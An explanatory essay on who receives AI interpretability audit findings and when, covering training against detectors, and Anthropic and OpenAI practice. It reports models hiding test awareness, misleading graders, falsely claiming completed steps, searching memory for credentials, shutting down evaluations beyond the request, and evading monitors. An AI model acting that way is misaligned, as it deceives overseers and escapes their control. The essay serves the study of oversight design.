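# Reporting lines and disclosure timing for AI interpretability audit findings

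## What is an interpretability audit, and why does it matter who is told the result?

An interpretability audit examines an AI model's internal computations to find faults that its behaviour may not show. Auditors look mainly for hidden objectives, which are goals the model pursues without disclosing them, and for concealed awareness of being tested. A model that can recognise a test can behave well until the test ends, so good answers alone prove little. The computations that produce those answers may reveal more.

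An audit's finding is whatever it reports. It can be just "pass" or "fail", or it can include the evidence and method behind the judgement. The training team are the obvious people to tell, because they choose the data, rewards and settings that shape the model and can change them to fix a fault. But they can also, in good faith, change the model until the signs of the fault disappear while the fault remains, and the next audit will then find nothing. So the reporting line and the disclosure timing matter as well as the quality of the audit. The reporting line determines who receives the auditors' findings and who may hire, pay or dismiss the auditors. The disclosure timing determines when each party learns of a finding during training or release.

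### Looking inside a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input text to produce an output. Engineers write a training objective, a formula that scores the model's output as a loss to reduce or a reward to increase, but they do not write the weights themselves. An algorithm adjusts the weights in many small steps that tend to improve the score. The resulting model often works very well without anyone knowing how. During training, the team saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which it can test, compare with one another or return to when something goes wrong. A frozen run is one whose weights will not change again before a release decision.

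While a model processes text it computes, at each layer of its network and for each token (a word or piece of a word), a long list of numbers known as the hidden state, or the activations. Interpretability researchers work on these lists, and their simplest instrument is the linear probe. A linear probe is a direction $w$ in the space of hidden states. Its score for a hidden state $h$ is $w \cdot h$, which grows as $h$ points further along $w$. One way to find a useful direction is to collect hidden states from two sets of texts, say prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like ordinary use, and to take the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

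$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{test}} - \mu_{\text{use}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{test}} - \mu_{\text{use}} \rVert}$$

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives an example. A model organism is a model with a known fault that researchers keep for study, and the fault here is that the model is aware of being tested but does not say so. The researchers built ten linear probes. Four come from differences of averages like the one above, read at the last token of the prompt. They trained the other six on cases where a model did state its awareness. The positive examples are activations from the token just before the first sentence that voices the suspicion, and the negative examples come from sentences of similar length and format in reasoning with no such suspicion. For each probe, they chose the layer that best separated the two classes in held-out examples from the base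 model, and they fixed that choice before applying the probe to the model organism. Good results would have been weaker evidence if they had chosen the layer by looking at the model organism itself.

Sparse autoencoders need less guidance than probes, which require the researcher to know in advance what to look for. They are small networks that learn to rebuild a hidden state from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. These directions, called learned features, often correspond to something a person can name. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) mentions features for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states and safety-relevant behaviours, but it also gives reasons to doubt what such discoveries establish. A probe can detect information in the hidden state that plays no part in the model's output. Researchers fit a sparse autoencoder after the model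 has been trained, so there is no guarantee that the model computes with the features it finds. An audit can therefore raise a false alarm over a concept the model never uses, or miss a fault that none of its directions captures.

Besides computing scores, auditors can examine a model's internal features. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses learned features to compare a panel of models. For each feature, it provides a written description, examples of text that activates the feature, and interventions in which the auditor changes the feature and observes the effect. The paper builds on earlier exercises in which researchers gave models hidden objectives, or deceptive behaviours that appear only on a trigger, then tested whether auditors could trace the root cause using the models' behaviour, training data and internal features.

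A finding can be a verdict alone, the name of a suspected fault, a set of inputs that trigger it, the training data that probably caused it, or the layer and direction in which a probe detected it. The last of these also specifies exactly what would have to change in the model for it to pass.

### How a finding gets back into the model

The most direct route is the training objective. Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) uses "interpretability-in-the-loop training" to mean any setup in which an interpretability system feeds into the loss or the reward. Byrnes added in a reply to a reader that the system could even be a team of researchers who stop the model after every step, study its activations for a week and return a score for scheming from 0 to 10. That would be hopelessly slow, but it would put the same kind of pressure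 on the model as an automatic probe, because the pressure comes from using the score in training.

Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 argument that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In Yudkowsky's words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this practice the Most Forbidden Technique in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives the example of a model that represents "cat" at the position [0.8, 0, 0.35]. If engineers penalise the model whenever its activations point that way, training can move "cat" to another position, and the model goes on representing cats with no penalty.

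For today's language models Byrnes thinks the objection is right. He defends only a different design, loosely modelled on the brain, in which the reward shapes the system's desires and cannot directly rewrite the beliefs that the detector inspects. Even there he later noticed a leak: if the system happens on a way of deceiving that does not set off the alarm, the reward will make it repeat that way more often. Nor does anybody have to choose this route on purpose, since, as the title of Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* indicates, a signal meant for oversight can enter training by accident. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.)

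A finding can also feed back into training through repair, when auditors report a fault and the training team changes something and trains again, perhaps from an earlier checkpoint. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) lists many such changes. The team can close the loophole in a training exercise that let the model cheat, discard the samples in which the model misbehaved, or write down a principle that covers the whole class of misbehaviour and train the model to reason from it. It can also penalise whatever a classifier catches, but the post calls this "pretty likely to teach hard-to-detect misbehavior", and it amounts to the objective route again. In the other cases, people's judgement rather than a formula connects the finding to the weights, so the team can address the cause of the fault, whereas a penalty acts only on its signs. But if the team then reruns the same audit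 and stops at the first pass, it can't tell whether the repair removed the fault or only moved its signs.

The remaining route is selection among candidates. The team trains several models, or trains one and starts over with another method if it fails, and keeps a model that passes. The team uses the finding only to choose which model to keep, not to change any candidate's weights.

### MacDermott's example

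Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that selection is not just a weaker form of the same pressure. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* restates his argument. Suppose a developer has a list of training ideas, one in ten of which produces an aligned model, meaning one that really pursues what its developers want. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

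Suppose first that the developer keeps the test for the end, discards any model that fails, and draws a fresh idea from the list. Of every 1,000 models trained this way, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned and 90 of those pass too, by luck. A passing model is therefore as likely to be aligned as not:

$$P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

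The developer might put the test into the training objective by penalising models that fail. MacDermott assumes that for every misaligned model that fails, there is another with slightly different weights that is just as misaligned but passes. Training can then avoid the penalty by making a small change to the weights that leaves the model misaligned. Nearly all of the 900 misaligned models end up passing along with the 100 aligned ones, so a model that passes has about a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as at the start of the list of ideas.

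The 50% follows from the set-up by Bayes' rule, but the 10% is MacDermott's prediction of what training would do. He concedes that nobody can be sure how a penalty changes the path training takes.

He also offers a comparison relevant to disclosure. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and each tests people by asking them to translate one sentence. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them. Bob puts up a poster round the corner announcing the prize and the sentence, and the first passer-by looks up the translation. Bob uses the same test as Alice, but his is worthless because candidates could read the sentence beforehand.

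Only 180 of the 1,000 models pass, so the developer must expect to train between five and six models for each one it keeps, and large training runs are very expensive. The 50% chance that a passing model is aligned also depends on optimistic assumptions. If only 1% of ideas gave an aligned model and aligned models were just twice as likely to pass, MacDermott estimates that a passing model would have a 2% chance of being aligned. Real developers also use earlier test results to choose what to try next, rather than drawing ideas at random, so some information about the test influences the models. MacDermott thinks this influence is far smaller than that of training directly on the test, because in ordinary machine learning, developers who tune their methods on a validation set (data kept out of training) overfit to it much less than to the training data.

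### What happens when a team may try again

MacDermott's two cases omit the middle route, repair followed by another audit, where a reporting line can make the most difference. The illustrative arithmetic that follows is based on his numbers but does not come from his post.

Assume that the team audits a model, and if it fails, makes a repair and submits it again, up to a maximum of $n$ audits. Assume the worst about the repairs: they never turn a misaligned model into an aligned one, or the reverse, and only reshuffle whether the model happens to pass. On every audit a misaligned model then has a fresh 10% chance of passing and an aligned model a fresh 90% chance, independently of all earlier audits. The team stops at the first pass and abandons a model that fails all $n$ times. The chance that a passing model is aligned is then

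$$\frac{0.1\,(1 - 0.1^{n})}{0.1\,(1 - 0.1^{n}) + 0.9\,(1 - 0.9^{n})}$$

For 1,000 models this gives:

| Audits allowed | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2 | 99 | 171 | 37% |
| 3 | 100 | 244 | 29% |
| 5 | 100 | 369 | 21% |
| 10 | 100 | 586 | 15% |

With unlimited audits the figure falls to 10%, just as it would if the test had been in the training objective from the start. In this example, "pass" or "fail" results are enough to cause the drop, even though nobody cheats and the team never sees how the test works.

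A pass that follows earlier failures is weaker evidence of alignment than the averages in the table suggest. Of the models that pass the second audit after failing the first, 9 are aligned and 81 are not, so a model that passes at that stage has a 10% chance of being aligned. For a model that first passes on the third audit, the chance is about 1%. Anyone who sees only the final certificate, and not the earlier failures, will greatly overestimate the chance that the model is aligned.

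How closely real repairs resemble these depends mostly on whether they work. If about one repair in eleven actually made a misaligned model aligned, the figure would stay at 50% however many audits the team had. At one in five, it would rise to roughly 64% with three audits. The case against repair is therefore weaker than the table suggests, if the team understands the fault well enough to fix it sometimes. The independence assumption can also be wrong in either direction. A model whose repair changed nothing relevant will probably fail again for the same reason, in which case the table is too pessimistic. But the table is too optimistic if the team knows which layer and direction the probe reads, since each repair could then have much more than a 10% chance of hiding the signs.

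### Objections to the example

One reader replied to MacDermott that training ideas probably do not succeed or fail independently. Perhaps alignment is easy and many ideas work, or it is hard and practically none do. Suppose, at the extreme, that there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. Trying a new idea after a failed test then doesn't change whether the model is aligned. It only gives the model another chance to pass by luck, so the table above applies to discarding just as it does to useless repairs. MacDermott agreed that his argument matters only where some ideas work and others do not. He added that even if alignment is easy, he doubts that literally everything would work, so testing would still help. That seems fair, but it leaves open how different a new attempt must be to count as separate. Two checkpoints from the same run, or two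 runs with slightly different settings, would hardly count.

The other objection concerns which signals should be used in training. The commenter dil leik og replied that the post "oversimplifies a complex reality". The ordinary training objective may already favour models that pass the test, even if the developer never trains on the test itself. Training on a signal may make it less informative but still raise the share of models that are aligned, so a developer with a limited retraining budget has to weigh both effects.

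With MacDermott's numbers, a test kept out of training raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:9 to 1:1. If training on the test made it completely uninformative, the second effect would have to raise the share of aligned models from one in ten to one in two for that training to break even.

That can happen, at least on a small scale. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which the research organisation FAR labelled training examples with a lie detector that reads the model's activations. Under one common training method, models learned to evade a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and they lied more than 85% of the time. When the detector caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. By contrast, in an OpenAI experiment that the post also describes, a model trained under a monitor of its written reasoning kept cheating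 at coding tasks but stopped making the cheating obvious in that reasoning.

The post recommends training on some signals and keeping others back for evaluation. It cites the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who would rather train against a fixed probe and build a new one for the final check. He prefers this to refitting the probe during training, which seems likely to leave the model with nothing that probes can easily read. Holding signals back works only if they do not fail in the same places as the signals used in training, and researchers do not yet have a good way to measure that overlap.

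Even people who favour training on some internal signals want to keep other signals out of training. An audit is held out if nobody uses its results to train the model or to tune repairs to it, and keeping it held out depends partly on how the work is organised.

### The choices a design must make

Someone has to decide who receives the finding. A training team can use it to change the model through any of the routes. The weights cannot be altered by a committee of the company's board, a regulator or an external certifier, which judges a model against a standard. Unless these recipients pass the finding on, they can use it only to allow or refuse a release. They can also keep the record of failed attempts, which a team eager to release the model has little reason to publicize.

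The next decision is how much of the finding to pass on. Verdict-only disclosure, which tells the training team only whether the model passed or failed, keeps the team from targeting the probe but also from understanding the fault. This makes successful repairs, already only one in eleven, harder to achieve. Since a verdict alone is enough to produce the decline in the table, limiting detail does little good unless the number of attempts is also limited.

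The timing of disclosure also matters, because a finding delivered mid-run can shape every later checkpoint, for better or worse. A finding held until the run is frozen cannot change that model before the release decision, but by then the company has already paid for the run. If the model fails the audit, the company must either discard it or reopen training. A freeze also protects only one run, because the same team will usually train the next model and may by then know what the auditors found in the last one.

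## How do findings reach the training team at AI companies today?

AI companies publish much more about what their audits find than about who receives the findings. Readers have to piece together the reporting lines from system cards (developers' published reports on new models), risk reports, research papers and press coverage of particular decisions. Anthropic's documents are the most useful for this because they cover both the audit tools and what the company did with the results.

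### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic audited it with a tool that turns activations into ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes a single activation and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor sees only that text and tries to recover the activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the text and $\hat{h}(z)$ the reconstruction, training reduces the average squared error

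$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

so the verbalizer earns more reward for a text that lets the reconstructor get closer to the original. By the end of training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers got readable texts by first training both models on summaries written by another Claude model. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the verbalizer's wording did not contain a private code. The bigger problem is that the texts, though they usually get the theme of a passage right, often contain false details, such as the name of a king whom the passage never mentions. The researchers trust a claim more when it recurs over several neighbouring tokens, and they check the texts with other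 methods. In one case, they gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and returned to it. A separate method, which estimates how much each learned feature contributes to an output, supported this explanation.

The audit also found that the model could be aware of being tested without saying so. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether the model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is going to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test, but the text for its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

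To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the text for any of them referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test. Among Anthropic's internal coding sessions, which were real work, 2 of 50 counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

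Nobody can compare these figures with what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the figures moved in the expected direction. Rewriting test prompts to look more like ordinary requests lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations. Pushing the model's activations towards or away from a direction for test awareness raised or lowered it as expected. These results are decent evidence that the method detects something real. The percentages mean little, because they depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. In the blackmail test, the method gave a lower figure than the rate at which the model openly stated its suspicion.

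Researchers in the same audit traced another fault to the training data. Early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The verbalizer's texts referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched to it, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

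A finding like this is easy to hand over because whoever looks after the data can correct the examples without learning anything about the verbalizer. The finding about test awareness is more awkward because it doesn't come with a cause, and the most obvious way to act on it would be to train the model until the texts stop mentioning tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not say who received either finding, but they thank Anthropic's pretraining and finetuning teams for training the models, so the auditors and the trainers were at least partly different people.

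The auditors could search the training data, which an outside auditor might not be allowed to do. One of the paper's experiments suggests that an auditor may not always need to. The researchers had AI agents audit a small model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known errors in reward models (models that score answers during training) and to conceal that it did so. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without seeing any training data, which agents could not do reliably with earlier tools. This was only one model, though, and when the researchers trained an autoencoder on a later layer, its texts did not mention reward models. An outside auditor would also need access to the weights, because the autoencoder starts as a copy of the model.

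Compute also limits the tool's use. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation it explains, so running it on every token of a large training run is infeasible. For now, that also makes it a poor candidate for a training objective. Linear probes need far less compute, so this limit doesn't protect them from being used as training objectives.

### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a new checkpoint as soon as evaluations during training suggested it was ready. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the successor to Opus 4.6, reports that the model improved so much during training that the company worried about what the model might do inside Anthropic's own systems, so it added a 24-hour review. People from the alignment, interpretability and security teams examined the model while Anthropic restricted it to a small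 testing group and kept it away from coding agents and similar internal tools.

The reviewers ran about a dozen checks in parallel. An automated auditor probed the model for bad behaviour, both with and without its internal signs of test awareness suppressed. The reviewers replayed a week of real prompts from Anthropic's coding agents and looked over the model's recent behaviour in training. They tested its ability to evade safeguards, checked whether it was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous capabilities, and measured how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning. Security specialists tried to get it to steal model weights or cryptographic keys.

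The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Even under pressure, the model refused to help steal weights or keys. But it was better than its predecessor at completing covert side tasks without a monitor flagging them. It also sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not, or submitted proofs it knew were wrong. Research leadership reviewed the recommendation, and the company opened the model to internal use on 24 February 2026.

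The worst behaviour appeared only after that. Early versions searched the memory of running programs for credentials. When a researcher asked one to end a single evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations across the company. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions, and concedes that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them internally.

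Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed these problems. They arose in very long working sessions, which the automated auditor has trouble simulating. Only a few testers had access to the model, so it was given a narrower range of tasks, and the deadline led people to concentrate on the most blatant failures. The behaviours were also rare. Anthropic's monitoring later found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, so a tester would have to read more than 10,000 to expect to find one. The company describes the review as a "coarse go/no-go check", but still thinks it was worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with a rehearsal on an even earlier checkpoint.

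The review put a decision between the auditors and the rest of the company, but that decision was only about internal use, not whether training should continue. Anthropic later adjusted the training in response to the incidents. The system card describes the recipient only as "research leadership." If those leaders were also in charge of training, the people who judged the model safe enough to use could also change it.

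Most of the testing took place outside the 24-hour window. Anthropic runs its automated behavioural audit regularly during training, and several researchers repeatedly reviewed summaries drawn from several hundred thousand training transcripts. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite, Anthropic's interpretability researchers found internal signs that Mythos Preview considered it might be in a test. They also looked at training transcripts. In one, the model used a macro although the instructions forbade it, and added a line to its code declaring that it had used none. Output from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the line was meant to mislead the grader, but the model's written reasoning showed no sign of this.

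### What Anthropic does with the results

Findings like that one arrive while the weights can still change. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day in April as the system card, sets out what the company may do with them. Anthropic does not train directly against its alignment audits or against the monitors that watch training and deployment, but it sometimes acts on what they reveal, so the results inform training "indirectly". It tests any resulting repairs on a separate evaluation, not on the audit itself.

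Anthropic warns that frequent iteration against an evaluation, with many possible ways to adjust training, could have a similar effect to training on the evaluation directly. It judges that risk low for Mythos Preview, but it is assessing its own work. In its account, Anthropic does not report how many times someone changed the training after an audit and then audited the model again. The value of a pass depended heavily on that number in the arithmetic based on MacDermott's example.

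The account doesn't name a recipient either. It uses "we" for whoever detects a problem, finds its cause and changes the training. Anthropic made the unredacted risk report available to its internal Stress-Testing Team and to its technical employees more broadly, so the training team can presumably read it. The company restricts how they may use a finding but apparently doesn't stop them from learning about it.

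An experiment in the same report gives some idea of how much such knowledge could help a model evade detection. Anthropic took training transcripts in which a model had cheated and a monitor reliably noticed, and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them so that the monitor would be less likely to notice. With one attempt per transcript, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still flagged every kind of cheating often enough to count as a severe issue. When Anthropic allowed up to ten rounds of five versions each and showed the model the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the cheats fell below that threshold.

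The experiment added more attempts and access to the monitor's reasons at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the difference. It also involved a model that was trying to escape detection, unlike a training team acting in good faith. Anthropic calls the second setting unrealistically adversarial because it does not train against this monitor. That answers the worry about the training objective, but it is less reassuring for repair, where people read the alarms, change something and check again.

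### A barrier that failed by accident

Anthropic also tries to keep chains of thought out of the reward, so that the model does not learn to omit its misbehaviour from them. The company made one deliberate exception, for some training examples from earlier models that had passed through filters with access to the reasoning. A technical error also gave the reward code, the program that scores each attempt, access to the chain of thought in a number of training environments.

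The error affected about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score answers by what people are likely to prefer. The same error had affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

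Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the way the model reasons, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. SHADE-Arena is a test in which a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for previous models. A more capable model might have improved anyway, so the rise is weak evidence about the error's effect.

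This leak involved the model's written reasoning rather than an audit finding, but a rule that keeps audit scores out of training could fail in the same way. The training team might fully intend to follow the rule while a scoring program reads a file it should not be able to open. Someone with access to the training code has to check what the programs can read.

OpenAI had a similar accident, in which it graded models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's analysis of the accident, including the evidence that it had not made the models' reasoning harder to monitor. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. In this case an outside party did examine the evidence, but only after the training.

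Anthropic's documents describe its practice as of April 2026. It has since released newer models, including Opus 5.5, and may handle findings differently now.

### Who approves at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has been more specific about who must approve a training run. On 29 September 2026 it published guidelines on safety cases for reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of an activity are acceptable, and OpenAI treats it as a goal rather than a standard it already meets. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a newsletter post that summarises the guidelines, lists the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist as the approvers. The post recommends adding the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not confined to one level of management. The research lead is presumably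 close to the training team, so at least one approver with a stake in the run would be judging evidence against going ahead with it.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should also keep chains of thought hidden from automated graders under the guidelines, the barrier that had failed at both companies. They should monitor runs live, with alerts that reach a person on call and can pause the run automatically. They should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress.

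A threshold like this can block a run, but it also gives the training team a number to bring down. The team could do that by making the tests more realistic, or merely by removing the signs that the measurement picks up. The newspaper's summary does not cover who takes the measurement or what the team may do after a run is blocked.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. For the later stages, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to the public. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but the wording leaves open which cases go to either body. When OpenAI revised its risk framework in 2025, the advisory group made recommendations and management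 made the final decisions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies the company's risk process to externally deployed models and only in some cases to internal use. A finding about a model still in training could therefore fall outside that process.

OpenAI has also used findings to decide whether to begin a run. In August 2026 it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how its models behaved. Finding a fault at that point wastes much less compute than finding it after the large run. But results from the small runs can shape the large one, so an audit used on the small runs is no longer fully held out when the large one ends.

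Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is a rule about response plans, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*. When a model reaches an alert threshold, a body such as the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust & Compliance Council reviews and approves the plan for dealing with it. Someone must receive the test result and write the plan before that review, but the quoted rule does not specify who, or whether the training team sees the result first.

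### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of an internal finding. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She said it also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. The model had improved in other ways, such as being less inclined to give up on hard tasks, but Jain did not think this made up for the failures.

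The press accounts do not establish who received the test results. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* attributes the warning to researchers who flagged the behaviour during testing, without naming them or the person they told. Jain explained the decision in public and, as head of safety systems, must have known the results, but Rai and NDTV Profit both attribute the decision to OpenAI without identifying Jain or anyone else as the person who made it. Nothing in the coverage confirms that the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and management accepted it, though one might guess so from the company's general procedures.

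The reported failures were behavioural, and the accounts mention no interpretability audit, but the case shows where a finding can go after it has blocked a release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and build future GPT-6 models from it. This is the repair route, starting from an earlier checkpoint. It is a sensible way to save an expensive model, and the extra training may well correct the fault. But if OpenAI uses the same tests on the next candidate, a pass will be weaker evidence because it follows a known failure. The training team will also know which kinds of behaviour the tests caught, since Jain described them to a newspaper.

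## How does the audit committee work in corporate governance, and what does it protect against?

An audit committee is a group of directors that appoints a company's auditors, oversees their work and receives their reports. Investors in a public company rely on accounts that its managers prepare, so an outside accounting firm checks those accounts. If managers could choose the firm and set its fee, they could press it to overlook bad news, or replace it with one that would. The committee model gives those powers to directors who have no other job at the company.

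The United States has put this model into law, mostly in section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. Congress added that section in 1995 and expanded it in 2002 through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The model was already familiar by then. Romano (2005), in *Quack Corporate Governance*, argues that many of Sarbanes-Oxley's governance rules were proposals reformers had promoted for years, rather than rules Congress devised in response to those frauds.

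### Who hires the auditor

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, now part of section 10A in the U.S. Code, makes the audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. The auditor reports directly to the committee, which also settles any disagreement between the auditor and management over financial reporting. The committee decides how much the company must pay the auditor and any lawyers or other advisers the committee hires, so managers can't withhold money from an inquiry. The auditor's fee still comes from the company being audited, a conflict of interest that certifiers also have.

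The committee must also set up a procedure for handling complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. Without this procedure, the committee would depend on managers and auditors for nearly all its information.

Every member of the committee must be an independent director. A member may not accept any consulting, advisory or other fee from the company apart from pay for serving on the board and its committees, and may not be affiliated with the company or its subsidiaries. Because this test covers only money and corporate ties, a close friend of the chief executive can pass it.

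A company that breaks these rules can lose its stock exchange listing, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, turned section 301 into listing requirements. The company gets a chance to correct the defect first. Newly listed companies have more time to comply. They need one independent committee member when they list, a majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year, according to Mondaq's *SEC adopts standards relating to listed company audit committees*.

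Other parts of section 10A are meant to keep the auditor independent of the company. An accounting firm may not keep a client's books, design its financial information systems or run its internal audit while also auditing it. The committee must approve most other work for the client in advance. The partners who lead and review the audit must step aside after five years. A firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief was employed by the firm and worked on the company's audit within the previous year.

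The auditor must also tell the committee which alternative accounting treatments it has discussed with management and which one it prefers. It must give the committee other important written communications with management, such as the schedule of unadjusted differences, which lists errors the auditor found but the company did not correct. Managers can still dispute an error with the auditor, but they can't settle the dispute without the committee's knowledge.

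### What happens when an auditor finds an illegal act

Sometimes an auditor comes across signs that a company has broken the law. The accounting firm must then judge whether an illegal act probably occurred and what it could cost, including fines and damages. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, section 10A sets out who must hear about it:

| Who reports | Who hears | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
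| The auditor | The appropriate level of management, and the audit committee | As soon as practicable |
| The auditor, if the company has not dealt with a serious act | The full board | As soon as practicable |
| The company | The SEC, with a copy of the notice to the auditor | One business day after the board receives the auditor's report |
| The auditor, if it receives no copy | The SEC | One further business day |

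The auditor reports to the full board only if three conditions hold. First, the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, meaning one large enough to matter to investors. Second, senior managers have not taken timely and appropriate action, and the board has not made them do so. Third, the auditor expects this failure to justify departing from its standard report or resigning.

Suppose a company has paid large bribes to win contracts, and its managers do nothing after the auditor tells them. If the auditor reports this to the board on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by Tuesday. If the auditor hasn't received a copy of the notice by the end of Tuesday, it must send its own report to the SEC by Wednesday. It must send the report even if it resigns, so a company can't hide the matter from the SEC by forcing its auditor out.

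Private parties cannot sue an audit firm over what it states in a report to the SEC under these provisions, and the SEC can fine a firm that wilfully fails to send one.

The one-day deadlines are less strict than they look, because they start only when the board receives the auditor's report. Before that, the auditor has to decide whether the company's response is "timely and appropriate", and managers who keep promising a remedy could delay that decision for a long time. PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities*, a second-hand summary of an SEC notice, describes such reports as rare and gives the SEC's estimate of the added paperwork as five hours a year in total. The reports may be rare because the threat of one makes companies act, or because auditors seldom conclude that the conditions hold.

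### The internal auditor's two reporting lines

Outside auditors work for an accounting firm, but most large companies also have internal auditors, employees who examine the company's controls throughout the year. An AI company's own interpretability researchers are in a similar position because their budgets and careers depend on the organisation they examine.

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, deals with this by having the head of internal audit, or chief audit executive, report to the board or its audit committee about the audit work and to the chief executive about administration. Standard 7.1 of the Institute's Global Standards requires the board to establish a direct reporting relationship with the chief audit executive, according to the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors. Senior managers must let the internal auditors work without interference.

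Oversight of internal audit's work is hard to separate from its administration. The international Institute's 2016 guidance counted budgeting and evaluations as administrative matters, yet a manager who controls either can considerably influence the work. *A critical analysis of the independence of the internal audit function*, a survey of Australian chief audit executives, identified threats to independence where the chief executive or finance chief approved the internal audit budget, where the audit committee did not have the sole say over appointing and dismissing the chief audit executive, and where the company treated internal audit as a stepping stone to other jobs. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors warns that people can easily overstep dual reporting lines, with "independence lost even when it appears to be in place on paper".

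### Who learns about weak controls

A control is a procedure for preventing or catching errors, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. Auditors often find that controls are missing or do not work. These findings are the closest accounting equivalent to an interpretability finding because they describe a fault in the system rather than a crime.

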